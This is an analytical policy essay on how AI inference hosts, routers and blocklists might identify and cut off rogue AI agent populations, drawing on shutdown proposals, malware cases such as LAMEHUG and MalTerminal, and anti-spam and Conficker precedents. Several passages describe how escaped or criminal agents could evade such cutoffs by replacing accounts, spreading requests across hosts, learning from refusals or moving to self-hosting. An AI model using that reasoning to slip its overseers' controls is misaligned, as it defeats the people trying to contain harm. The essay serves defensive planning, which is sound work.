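Ordinary outages give some idea of how far the damage from a broad cutoff order could spread. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, disrupted services as different as Snapchat, Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on technology, mentioned the outage in a June 2026 debate (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). She said that AWS and Microsoft together had an estimated 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, and that the government did not track how much its own departments relied on them. Officials who do not know which public services use a host cannot predict what will stop working if they shut it down.

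An amendment to the same bill would give ministers that kind of power over hosts. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let the government order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys, if a compromise involving AI posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. The objection about hospitals and utilities applies most strongly to shutting down a whole data centre, since unrelated customers often share one.

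Refusing particular accounts would do much less damage, which answers most of the objection about ordinary customers. But it depends on the routers taking part. A host that could act only on its own accounts might have to bar a router and everyone who uses it.

Narrow targeting also helps less if the agents have broken into a legitimate customer's account. A hospital's appointment system and a group of agents might use the same access key, and cancelling it would stop both. If the hospital had given each of its programs a separate key, the host could cancel only the stolen one. Essential services could also register in advance, so that someone at the host would phone them before cutting them off. Registration would protect patients but give agents a reason to target the registered accounts.

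### Political opponents and competitors

Governments and companies could also use a cutoff power against people who have done nothing dangerous. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, and PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to it, within about a week. No court had found that WikiLeaks had broken the law. A standing agreement among hosts, routers and payment companies would make such refusals easier to arrange, and it would apply to AI agents, which many people now use to research and write.

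Several people suspected a political motive behind the Fable 5 order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used. Rozenshtein reports that the defence secretary celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its reasons. According to David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, the government acted because the safeguards had a grave weakness and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

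These facts don't prove retaliation, and Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says his criticism doesn't depend on it. He objects that no independent party checked the claim and that the government left no public written record. Without such a record, outsiders cannot easily tell an honest emergency order from a vindictive one.

A competitor also played a part. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found the weakness, and its chief executive took their findings to the Treasury secretary. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power but also competes with it, as Elly Rostoum notes in an article for CEPA, an American policy institute. Amazon may have been sincerely worried, and a company in its position may be the first to notice a problem. Still, the hosts in a cutoff agreement would mostly sell the same open models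 to the same customers, so any of them could gain by reporting a rival's largest client.

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, made a similar argument when it opposed an earlier California bill. It claimed that requiring kill switches would stop anyone from developing open-source AI, because a developer's competitors could shut down its work. A stronger version of this objection is that developers of open-weight models could never comply with such a requirement, but a cutoff by hosts would not impose one. It might even help these developers by giving governments an alternative to restricting the release of weights. But if hosts withdrew an entire model whenever some agents misused it, its developer would lose most of its paying users without having done anything wrong.

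Limiting the power to specific conduct, such as breaking into computers or paying with stolen cards, would protect most lawful speech. It would also make a false report easier to disprove, because the accuser would have to describe an event that the host could look for in its records. But someone would still have to judge whether hundreds of similar accounts belonged to an agent population or, for example, to a campaign group whose volunteers all used the same software.

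### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

Anthropic said the June letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. Legion LegalTech, a customer that said losing access was eroding its viability as a business, had to sue. When the government lifted the controls, the commerce secretary said only that it had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). A private blocklist could be worse, because the customer might not know who added the entry or which company to sue.

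Rasser offers the most detailed reply. He wants a new agency that would match the remedy to the danger, from a software patch and monitoring up to an emergency order. For an acute threat, the agency would issue a temporary order after a 72-hour review. It would have to give its reasons in writing within 30 days, with independent evidence. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and the courts could review it.

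This would have dealt with most of the complaints about the Fable 5 order, but it is too slow for a cutoff because the agents would be gone after 72 hours. Companies would have to refuse service first and hold the review afterwards, perhaps with a 72-hour limit on any refusal that hasn't been reviewed. Some innocent customers would then be cut off for up to three days before anyone looked at their case.

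Graduated steps have a similar problem, since a mild first step warns the agents. Companies could instead act on every suspected account at the same time, cutting off the accounts they were sure about and putting a low spending limit on the doubtful ones. Agents in the doubtful group would notice the limit and might escape, but the cutoff would hurt fewer innocent customers.

Appeals are hard to arrange because agents could file them too. If a cutoff stopped 7,290 agents, as in the earlier example, the surviving agents could file a well-written appeal for each one, and customers barred by mistake would have to wait in the same queue. Companies could ask for proof that agents would find hard to fake, such as an office visit or a call from someone the company already knew. A large hospital could provide that quickly, but a small firm in another country might not.

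Sobel's amendment shows how easily a proposal can overlook these customers. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. If the government itself then closed premises or turned off systems to enforce the rules, it would have to give written reasons, and the High Court could cancel its requirements or order compensation. But the text gives the notice and the right to apply to the court to the system's operator or provider, and does not mention the businesses and public services that rely on the system. It also sets no end date for a shutdown.

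An expiry date would limit the harm from a mistake that nobody corrected, but it would also help agents that had saved their logs and could wait. Gruetzemacher advised keeping measures against an adversary in place until someone had verified that the threat was gone. Companies could reconcile expiry dates with that advice by letting each entry expire separately unless someone renewed it with evidence about that account. The agents would probably benefit from some of the lapses, but a population that regained a few accounts at a time would be less dangerous than one that regained them all at once.

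### Whether governments would act anyway

Supporters of a formal power argue that governments will improvise without one. The June order supports them, because the government shut down two models without any power designed for the purpose. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June, and that the bill would provide clear authority and a graduated response. Rasser thinks an agency with strict rules would be less open to capture than a system in which the outcome depends on which executives have access to which ministers.

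A purpose-built cutoff power would be easier to use. The Fable 5 order affected so many people that security experts, a senator and foreign politicians objected within days, and the government reversed it in less than three weeks. A cutoff that wrongly barred two hundred small customers would attract far less attention. Narrow targeting would reduce the harm from each order, but it would also weaken the public pressure that helps to correct bad ones. Publishing how many accounts the companies refused, and how many they later restored, would replace some of that pressure. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that current proposals don't make clear who would use such a power, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified.

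Mistakes could also make later cutoffs less effective. O'Grady doubts that foreign governments will want American agents if developers have to keep a remote kill switch, and Rostoum thinks allied governments will remember that the United States cut off access without warning. Rasser fears that unpredictable shutdowns will push customers towards Chinese models. Customers who use an open-weight model can keep it and move to a host in a country outside the agreement. If many legitimate customers did so, those hosts would grow, and agents could more easily buy inference where the cutoff could not reach them.

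## Whether hosts could tell which customers are the agents

Companies could avoid much of the harm that critics fear by refusing only the misbehaving agents' accounts, but they would first have to identify those accounts. The choice of model is little help, because thousands of businesses use the same open-weight models. Honest customers also run agents, often with the same software. Companies would therefore have to rely on what they know about each customer, which differs between routers and hosts.

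### What routers and hosts can see

OpenRouter asks new customers for very little information. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), customers may have to give an email address or other contact details, and they buy between $5 and $25,000 of credit at a time through the payment company Stripe or the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), OpenRouter may also collect a customer's internet address, operating system and time zone, and may use personal data to investigate fraud and abuse. DeepInfra, a host of open-weight models, collects much the same from its direct customers. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists a name, an email address, an internet address, the time of each request and details of Stripe payments.

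A host learns much less about a customer who arrives through a router.

| Information | Router | Host selling directly | Host behind a router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The customer's | The customer's | The router's, sometimes with a code for the user |
| Access key | The customer's | The customer's | The router's, unless the customer supplies their own |
| Payment | Each purchase of credit | Each payment | The router's payments |
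| Internet address | The customer's | The customer's | Usually the router's, sometimes with the customer's country |
| Timing and size of requests | Every request through the router | Every request to that host | Only the requests the router sends it |
| Text of requests | Passes through, rarely stored | Passes through, storage varies | Passes through, storage varies |

Some hosts require an identity for each user, so OpenRouter sends them a hash, a scrambled code that stays the same for one user without revealing who it is. A developer whose app has many users can add a label for each of them, which OpenRouter works into the code. Without labels, all the app's users share one identity, and OpenRouter's *User Tracking* warns developers that a block triggered by one user can then affect the whole account. If an agent took over one student's login to a tutoring app with 40,000 students and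 no labels, the host might be unable to refuse the agent without refusing every student.

Even if the router gives the host a separate code for each user, only the router can match a code to an email address or a payment. A host that finds a suspicious user can ask the router to act, and OpenRouter's terms allow it to suspend a customer's access to a model when the model's provider asks. The router could then look for other accounts with the same owner, which the host could not do.

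### When nobody keeps the text

The text of the requests would often be the best evidence, because each request includes the agent's goal and log. But many customers send confidential material and do not want the host to keep a copy.

OpenRouter records details such as the length and speed of every request. It keeps the text only if the customer agrees or a narrow exception applies, such as suspected child sexual abuse material. Each host behind the router sets its own policy. OpenRouter sorts the hosts into three groups: some keep nothing after processing a request, some may keep text only to prevent abuse, and some keep it for a stated period and may train models on it.

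DeepInfra belongs to the first group, with exceptions. In its *Terms of Service* (2026), the company promises to delete requests and replies after processing them, but it may keep records needed to investigate fraud, security incidents or abuse. According to DeepInfra's *Data privacy*, its logs normally contain an identification number, the cost and the model settings for each request, and the company may log the text of a small portion of requests for debugging or security.

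These exceptions would let a host start recording a suspected account, but not recover its earlier requests. An investigator who learned on Friday that an account had attacked a hospital on Monday might find only the times and costs of its requests. Still, the agents may not notice the recording, so gathering evidence this way need not add to the delay.

A company can also examine text without storing it. OpenRouter announced that from 27 October 2026 it would screen all requests in transit for child sexual abuse material, including those of customers who had asked it to keep nothing. A router could probably screen in a similar way for passages known to come from a dangerous agent population. But this would find only passages someone had already identified, and customers who accept screening for child abuse material might object to a growing list of other searches.

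Two developers of closed models think it isn't enough to check requests one at a time. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, whereas its existing safeguards for customers with no-retention terms judged each interaction separately. It previewed a system that would look across interactions and still honour those terms. It also reserves the right to withdraw those terms from particular customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic requires logs, which it considers "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

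Identifying the agents is harder with open-weight models, because one population's requests may go to dozens of competing hosts. The router is better placed to connect those requests, but by default it doesn't store the text it would need.

### Which clues would last

An access key is the most precise clue. If investigators find the key that an agent used in an attack, the company that issued it can look up the account and cancel the key within seconds. Canceling it harms hardly anyone else, unless the agent stole the key. But the clue is useless once the agent has another key.

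Payment details should link the agents' accounts for longer than keys do, because cards and wallets are harder to replace. Agents that opened a hundred accounts may have paid for them with only a few cards or wallets. OpenRouter already forbids a single user from creating multiple accounts, so it would have grounds to investigate accounts that share a card. A shared card is weak evidence by itself, since a consultant might pay for several clients' accounts.

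Internet addresses are even weaker evidence. A whole university may share one address, and the address of a rented server may belong to a different customer next week.

Copies of the same agent probably start with much the same instructions, and a long passage that appears word for word in 500 accounts is unlikely to be a coincidence. The host would have to ignore text that comes with popular agent software, because everyone who uses the software sends it. Any other shared passages could connect accounts that share no payment details. Agents may rewrite their own instructions as they work, so their wording would probably match less over time.

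The agents' behavior is probably the most durable clue, because it follows from their goal. Agents that make money by breaking into computers have to keep asking for help with break-ins, whichever account they use. But security companies ask for much the same help, as the Fable 5 dispute showed. A host also sees only part of the activity if the agents use several companies. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* notes that criminals who spread their requests over several sessions and models look less suspicious to each AI company.

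The agents' victims could also supply clues. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) notes that several kinds of AI-driven malware have to send stolen documents to an outside model for analysis, and proposes putting hidden markers in documents as a safeguard. A host that recognised a marker in a request would have reason to suspect theft, even if it knew nothing about the customer. But the host would have to inspect the text, and the markers would reveal only agents that handled marked documents.

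### Malware that carried its own keys

The closest real cases are malicious programs that get their next instructions from a hosted model. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported one called LAMEHUG, which attackers had emailed to government bodies while posing as a ministry representative. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), published by CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, links the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

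When someone opened the attachment, LAMEHUG sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returned Windows commands for collecting documents and information about the computer. LAMEHUG ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers' servers, according to MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues hacking methods.

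LAMEHUG, like many agents, reached its model through a router. In *Analyzing LAMEHUG*, Simonovich (2025) found that its requests went through Hugging Face's router to a host called Hyperbolic, and estimated that the attackers had used about 270 Hugging Face access keys. The requests probably looked to Hyperbolic like any other traffic from Hugging Face. The investigation started because people reported suspicious emails, and neither company seems to have raised the alarm.

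Once investigators had a copy of LAMEHUG, they could read the exact instructions it sent. Hugging Face could have cancelled all the keys together, and either company could have searched its traffic for the instructions. The case is good evidence that investigators can find such clues, but neither SSSCIP nor Simonovich reports whether anyone took these steps or whether they stopped the attacks.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for similar programs on VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes two searches covering a year of files. In one, the researchers looked for the distinctive patterns of AI companies' access keys. In the other, they looked for instructions written for a language model and used another language model to judge whether the instructions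 were malicious.

The researchers found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Paganini (2025) reports in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* that most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside. But the researchers also found MalTerminal, a previously unknown program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware or code for controlling a victim's computer. They found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack. Paganini notes that such programs are powerful but stop working properly if the AI company revokes their keys.

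Keys found in public files tend to stop working. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, tested 647 of them and found that about 99.5% no longer worked, though many came from older files and may have expired rather than been revoked. But revoking keys cannot stop a program that runs its own model. PromptLock, a ransomware prototype, runs a small open-weight model from OpenAI locally, so it needs no key from a host.

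Malware of this kind still seems to be rare outside laboratories. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42 of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples with some connection to AI. Unit 42 found only 12 of them on customers' computers. Most of those 12 were malware written with AI's help or disguised as AI software, rather than programs that consulted a model as they ran. The customer data ended in June 2025, a month before CERT-UA reported LAMEHUG, so the survey is weak evidence of how common such attacks are now.

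Agents would be harder to identify than these programs. LAMEHUG had to run on its victims' computers, where investigators could take it apart and read its instructions. An agent can attack other computers from a server it has rented, so its victims may never see its keys or instructions. LAMEHUG also relied on keys that its makers had obtained in advance, whereas an agent that loses a key can open another account. Finding and revoking keys would therefore probably be less effective against agents than against malware.

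### How many customers a cutoff would hit by mistake

If agents hold only a small share of a host's accounts, even an accurate detector can flag mostly legitimate customers. Suppose a host has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 2,000 belong to the agents, and its detector flags 90% of the agents' accounts and 1% of the others. If the host refuses every flagged account, it cuts off 1,800 accounts that belong to agents and 9,980 that belong to legitimate customers, so only about 15% of them belong to agents.

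In general, if *p* is the agents' share of accounts, *d* the share of them that the detector finds, and *f* the share of other accounts that it wrongly flags, then

agents' share of the accounts cut off = *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The host can raise the agents' share of flagged accounts far more by flagging fewer honest customers (lowering *f*) than by catching more agents (raising *d*). Catching every agent while still flagging 1% of honest customers would raise the share only from 15% to 17%. If the host instead left *d* unchanged and cut *f* to 0.01%, the share would rise to about 95%. The table also covers the case where the agents have only 200 accounts.

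| Agents' accounts | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Agents cut off | Customers cut off by mistake | Agents' share of those cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 1,800 | about 100 | 95% |
| 200 | 1% | 180 | 9,998 | 2% |
| 200 | 0.01% | 180 | about 100 | 64% |

Detection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act before many agents are self-hosting, because agents are then rarest among the host's customers. With a tenth as many agents, the same detector wrongly flags about as many legitimate customers but catches only a tenth as many agents.

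People could check the flagged accounts before the host refused them. With a 1% error rate, there would be 11,780 accounts to check, which would take 100 reviewers almost ten hours at five minutes per account. With a 0.01% error rate, they would finish in about an hour and a half. If the text of earlier requests was gone, the reviewers might not be able to tell the agents from other customers, however long they took.

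A host would usually do better to start with a few accounts that certainly belong to the agents and look for others connected to them. Suppose 5,000 accounts share a payment method or a distinctive passage of instructions with a confirmed agent, and 1,500 of them are agents. If the host ran the less accurate detector on these accounts alone, it would cut off 1,350 agents and only 35 honest customers. It would miss the 500 agents with no visible connection, so it would stop about two thirds of the population instead of 90%. Wijk's separate cells would make this method less effective.

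Honest customers with the same connections may also behave alike, which would make the detector less accurate within this group than among customers in general. A single account can also serve many people. Wrongly refusing the tutoring app would count as one false positive in these calculations but would affect 40,000 students.

### Identifiers for honest agents

Legitimate agents could also identify themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that would show people and services when they are dealing with an AI agent, and perhaps which one.

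Some companies already use a system called Web Bot Auth, which engineers are developing through the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The company operating an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request to a website with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. Anyone can put a false name in an ordinary web request, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature.

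OpenAI signs the web requests of its ChatGPT agent. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, checks such signatures for its customers. Amazon has added signing to a browser it rents out for agents to use, and Visa based its protocol for shopping agents on the same method. All four had started by the end of 2025.

These signatures help websites recognise visiting agents but do little for an inference host, because an agent's inference requests are separate from its website visits and don't normally carry a signature. The nearest equivalent is a label for each user of a developer's product. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends sending such a label but doesn't require it, and OpenRouter's version is also optional. A label can help a host isolate an agent that is misusing an honest developer's app, but it is little help if the agents hold the account themselves, because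 they then choose the labels.

Misbehaving agents might carry no identifier. People can download agent software and run it without registering anywhere, and agents that have escaped their operators have nobody to vouch for them. Other agents might carry a valid identifier. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the agent worked under a real company's verified account, and any signature made in that company's name would have been genuine.

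For now, a host can infer very little from a missing identifier, because most honest customers have none either. That would change if most customers adopted one. Suppose 90% of the 998,000 honest customers in the example had a verified identifier and none of the agents did. Refusing everyone without one would still bar 99,800 honest customers to stop 2,000 agents. But if the host used its detector only on the unverified accounts, a 1% error rate would produce 998 false positives, and agents would make up 64% of the accounts cut off, compared with 15% if it used the detector on every account.

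A host could get some of this benefit without a new standard by exempting long-standing customers whose staff it knows and examining the rest more closely. Most mistakes would then affect new customers and small foreign firms, and any agent that hijacked an exempt account would escape the closer check.

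## Whether anti-spam blocklists are a usable model

A company that has identified some of the agents still has to warn other companies quickly, in a form their computers can act on. Email companies have faced a similar problem for decades. Eric Ziegast of the anti-spam organisation MAPS created the first blocklist of the modern kind in 1997, according to Spamhaus Technology's *Busting Blocklist Myths* (2021). Spamhaus, a non-profit, now publishes one of the most widely used sets of lists, and said in November 2026 that it protected 4.5 billion mailboxes.

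### From spam trap to refusal

Suppose a criminal rents a server and sends out a million advertisements for fake pills. Some reach spam traps, which are email addresses that nobody uses and that have never asked for mail. *DNS Blocklist Basics* (Stith, 2020) explains that Spamhaus runs its own traps and honeypots (computers set up to attract attacks), and gets more data from hosting companies and internet providers. Researchers and software compare the evidence with Spamhaus's preset criteria. If the server meets them, Spamhaus adds the server's internet address to a blocklist.

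The criminal's server then tries to deliver another advertisement to a company whose mail server uses the list. Before accepting the message, the company's server reverses the order of the four numbers in the sender's address, adds Spamhaus's name to the end, and looks up the result in the system that normally translates website names into numerical addresses. If Spamhaus has not listed the address, the reply is "not found". Otherwise the reply is a code for the type of listing, such as 127.0.0.2 for a known source of spam or 127.0.0.4 for an infected computer. According to Spamhaus's *Frequently asked questions*, the lookup usually takes a few milliseconds.

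The company's server can now refuse the message, or accept it and mark it as junk. Refusing is better for an honest sender, who immediately gets a notice explaining why.

An honest sender whose server has been hacked must fix the problem before it can be removed from a blocklist. For Spamhaus's main list, the sender then explains the repair to its internet provider, which asks Spamhaus to remove the address. Spamhaus alone decides whether to remove it, and never charges. Other list operators have been less scrupulous. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) summarises guidance that list operators should publish their criteria and answer removal requests quickly, and that mail operators should avoid any list that charges for removal.

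Spamhaus rebuilds its main list every five minutes and distributes it through more than 80 servers worldwide, according to its *Frequently asked questions* on that list. Spamhaus Technology, its commercial sister company, says that a new entry takes less than 20 seconds from detection, and that in a five-minute attack, 90% of those affected will have protection. The 90% figure is plausible, because an entry added after 20 seconds would cover 93% of a five-minute attack. But the 20 seconds start when Spamhaus detects the attack. Spam traps make detection easy, since everything that reaches them is unwanted. An inference host has no equivalent and could take days to work out that an account belongs to an agent population.

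### Why nobody has to order the refusal

Spamhaus gives an opinion about an address to whoever asks, and the company receiving the mail decides which lists to use and what to do about a listed sender. Spamhaus itself cannot stop anyone from sending email. In an article reposted as Very Good Email's *How blocklists work*, it stresses that any blocking happens inside the receiver's own private network. The receiver therefore needs no court order or government permission. Inference hosts are in much the same position, because their terms usually let them refuse customers who break the rules.

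However, a host that refuses an agent achieves very little if the agent can buy the same inference elsewhere, whereas a company that uses a blocklist keeps spam out of its own employees' inboxes even if every other company ignores the list. The success of spam filtering is therefore good evidence that companies can share and apply a list quickly, but little evidence of whether a group of hosts could stop an agent population. Two cases from 2008 and 2009 are closer to a coordinated cutoff.

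### What happened when McColo went offline

McColo was a hosting company in California. Its customers included the controllers of several large botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that take orders from a criminal. These botnets mostly sent spam. Complaints to McColo had achieved nothing. In November 2008 the Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both withdrew their service. The hijacked computers kept running, but six major botnets lost contact with their controllers.

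Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, confirmed the fall in spam using the records of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spamhaus measured a drop of about 60% in attempts to deliver spam. Others' estimates of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because some of them counted only the spam that had already got past a blocklist. McColo regained a connection through another company, Telia, and the botnets began sending spam again, but Telia cancelled the connection within hours.

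Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reports that spam began to rise again after two weeks and took about four months to return to its old level. If 40% survived, the average doubling time was about three months. A population that doubled every two weeks, as in the earlier illustration, would have recovered in less than three weeks.

The McColo disconnection shows that a few companies can have a large effect within hours, without a court order, if they control something that the whole population needs. The agents' nearest equivalent to McColo would be a router, though an agent can use several hosts without one. Clayton found that just after the disconnection, the spam caught by a blocklist fell proportionately more than spam as a whole, so the list became less useful. His data on this point cover only a few of the provider's customers and half a month. Still, a cutoff of agents would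 probably also make blocklists less useful, since the agents that were easiest to recognise would go first and the survivors would be harder to identify.

### Blocking Conficker's meeting points

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself, and it infected millions of Windows machines from November 2008. Each infected computer used a formula to generate 250 new website names every day and tried to contact them for instructions, so there was no fixed controller to disconnect. The worm's creator only had to register one of those names, but anyone who worked out the formula could calculate the names in advance and register them first.

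The Conficker Working Group brought together Microsoft, security researchers, antivirus companies and the registries that manage domain endings such as .com and .org. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, waived its fees. The US Department of Homeland Security later commissioned a history of the effort, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which draws on interviews with 15 members.

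The author adapted quickly. Four days after the group announced itself in February 2009, a new version appeared that could receive updates without contacting a website. The next version generated 50,000 domain names a day under more than 110 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries, and let infected computers pass updates directly to one another. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to cooperate before the new names came into use on 1 April. It managed to block all of that day's names.

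By November 2009 the group had more than 300 member organisations. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), the group sent 110 registry operators a list each month of domain names for the months ahead, and an automatic system checked that each name was blocked before it came into use. The Rendon Group put the total blocked at several million names.

The group wrongly shut down a few legitimate websites, but seems to have restored all of them promptly. It usually researched domain names that already had owners, although some analysts say the Chinese authorities took over such names without checking them.

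The group had little room for error. In March 2009 it missed two or three names (The Rendon Group gives both numbers), and more computers upgraded to the new version as a result. Even if the group blocked 249 of the 250 names on a given day, or 99.6%, it could still fail. Like Conficker's author, an agent population needs only one gap, which in its case is a host with enough capacity that doesn't use the list.

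Cooperation was also incomplete and hard to sustain. Most of the country registries cooperated, but a few said local rules forbade it, and others wanted a court order before they would block a name someone already owned. Some registries later dropped out of the effort to block the 50,000 names, partly because of the cost. The members were mostly volunteers with other jobs, and several described burnout. When asked what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, they most often said to prepare for a longer effort.

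Nearly everyone interviewed thought the group had stopped the author from gaining control of the botnet, but they were judging their own work, and The Rendon Group notes that the author didn't seem to have tried very hard. In April the author sent fake antivirus software to some infected computers by the direct route, which the group could not block. Millions of computers remained infected, which the group saw as its biggest failure, and it had to keep blocking names for as long as the danger lasted. Hosts would face the same problem with agents that had kept their goals and logs.

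### What e360 v. Spamhaus settled

A listed sender may sue the blocklist's operator. In 2006 e360 Insight, a marketing company in Chicago, sued Spamhaus in Illinois for repeatedly listing its addresses, alleging defamation and interference with its business. Spamhaus, which was based in Britain, answered the suit, then withdrew its answer and let e360 win by default. The court awarded e360 $11,715,000.

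In 2007 an appeal court upheld the default judgment because Spamhaus had given up its defences, but threw out the damages and the order against Spamhaus (FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007)). The lower court then awarded $27,002, which the appeal court reduced to three dollars in 2011 (Justia's *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project* (2011)).

The result is only partly reassuring. Spamhaus had to fight for five years, and because it lost by default, no court decided whether the listings were lawful. e360 recovered almost nothing because it could not prove its losses. A firm that kept good accounts and lost all its inference for a week might recover much more. e360 also sued Comcast, an internet provider that had blocked its mail, and lost in 2008 because American law protects companies that block objectionable material in good faith. It is uncertain whether that protection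 would cover a host that refused a paying customer.

### A blocklist for inference

The same design could work for inference with several changes. *DNSBL Practice* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) notes that people already use such lists outside email, for example to control access to websites and verify transactions.

| Question | Email | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| What goes on the list? | Internet addresses, website names, malicious files | Payment details, account details, stolen keys, distinctive instructions |
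| Who checks it? | The receiving mail server | Routers, and hosts that sell directly |
| When? | Before accepting a message | When an account opens, when it buys credit, and at each request |
| Who runs it? | Spamhaus and similar organisations | A body that sells no inference |
| Who asks for a removal? | The sender's internet provider | A router, host or payment company that knows the customer |

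The list would need identifiers that last longer than an access key. Each entry would need a reason, a reference to the evidence, and start and end dates. The list could store the identifiers in scrambled form, so that a host could recognise its own customers but could not easily identify anyone else's.

Companies would have to check every request, because agents that already had accounts would never face the check for new customers. These checks would take few computing resources. A list of 100,000 scrambled identifiers of 32 bytes each takes up 3.2 megabytes, so each company could keep a copy and update it every few minutes. Spamhaus already supplies its heaviest users this way. A local copy would also let a host check its customers without revealing who they were to the list's operator.

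A host behind a router normally sees only the router's account, so the router would have to do most of the checking. A host that refused a request could return a special code meaning that the customer was on the blocklist, so that the router wouldn't send the request to another host or treat the refusal as a sign that the host was unreliable.

The operator should be neutral. The Conficker group kept its shared data at Georgia Tech, a university, partly because many of its members were competitors. Its members recommended hiring two or three people to manage the volunteers' work. An inference list would need more staff, because someone would have to review urgent evidence at any hour. Keeping two reviewers on duty around the clock takes at least nine people working 40 hours a week.

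A customer barred by mistake would receive a case number and ask a company that knew it to vouch for it. The operator could remove the entry from the next update while investigating. To discourage careless vouching, the operator could stop accepting requests from companies that repeatedly vouched for agents. New customers would find it hardest to get off the list because no company would know them well.

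Spamhaus also lists hosting companies that refuse to disconnect spammers and criminals, so email from their other customers may bounce. An inference list could likewise name hosts that knowingly served the agents, and routers could stop sending them traffic. This would put pressure on hosts that depend on routers for customers, but hardly any on a host that found its own.

### Where the analogy fails

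Accounts are much easier to replace than internet addresses. An agent can open one with an email address and $5 of credit, and when a company refuses it service, it loses only the unspent credit. If detection takes a day, adding the account to a list 20 seconds after detection makes almost no difference, because the agent has already had a day of inference and can open another account.

Spammers similarly register thousands of domain names and abandon each one after a short time. Spamhaus responded by listing every name registered in the past 24 hours, because honest owners rarely send email from a new name immediately. Hosts could likewise put a low spending limit on new accounts for the first day. That would slow agents that kept replacing their accounts, but it would also make honest developers in a hurry wait a day. Agents could still avoid the delay by opening spare accounts in advance.

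Hosts also have the opposite financial incentive from mail companies. A mail company saves money by refusing spam because it has less to store and filter, and its customers want the spam gone. A host that refuses an agent loses a paying customer to a competitor. If each of the 7,290 agents stopped in the earlier example spent $10 a day, the hosts would lose a total of $72,900 a day, and any host that ignored the list could collect some of it. Hosts have a better reason to take part if the agents pay with stolen cards, since the real cardholders will demand their money back.

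Confidentiality is also a smaller problem for email than for AI agents. A mail server sees the address of every sender that contacts it, so Spamhaus reveals little by listing an address. A host's customers expect it to keep their names, payment details and requests private, so it may not be free to share its best evidence.

Finally, agents can learn from a list that they have been identified. Anyone can look up an address on Spamhaus's website. An inference list would have to be private, but the more companies received it, the harder it would be to keep secret. The Conficker group's mailing list grew to at least 300 people, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. Agents could also learn from the refusals. If hosts refused each account as soon as someone listed it, the rest of the population would know after the first few refusals that they needed to find hardware.

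Giving each entry a start time would help with this. The operator could collect entries over several hours or days, distribute them in scrambled form, and have every company begin refusing service at the same minute. The agents would continue to do harm in the meantime, but for a population that could escape, one large refusal would probably be better than hundreds of small ones.

### What AI companies share

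AI companies have begun to share information about threats, but mainly among the largest developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and flaws in their models.

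Three of those members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell inference from open-weight models through their cloud businesses. But OpenRouter and specialist hosts such as DeepInfra did not sign, so the agreement would have left out many of the companies agents could turn to. It also mostly covers what models can do and how people attack or misuse them, whereas a cutoff depends on information about particular customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have separately shared technical details of some misuse with other companies, but case by case.

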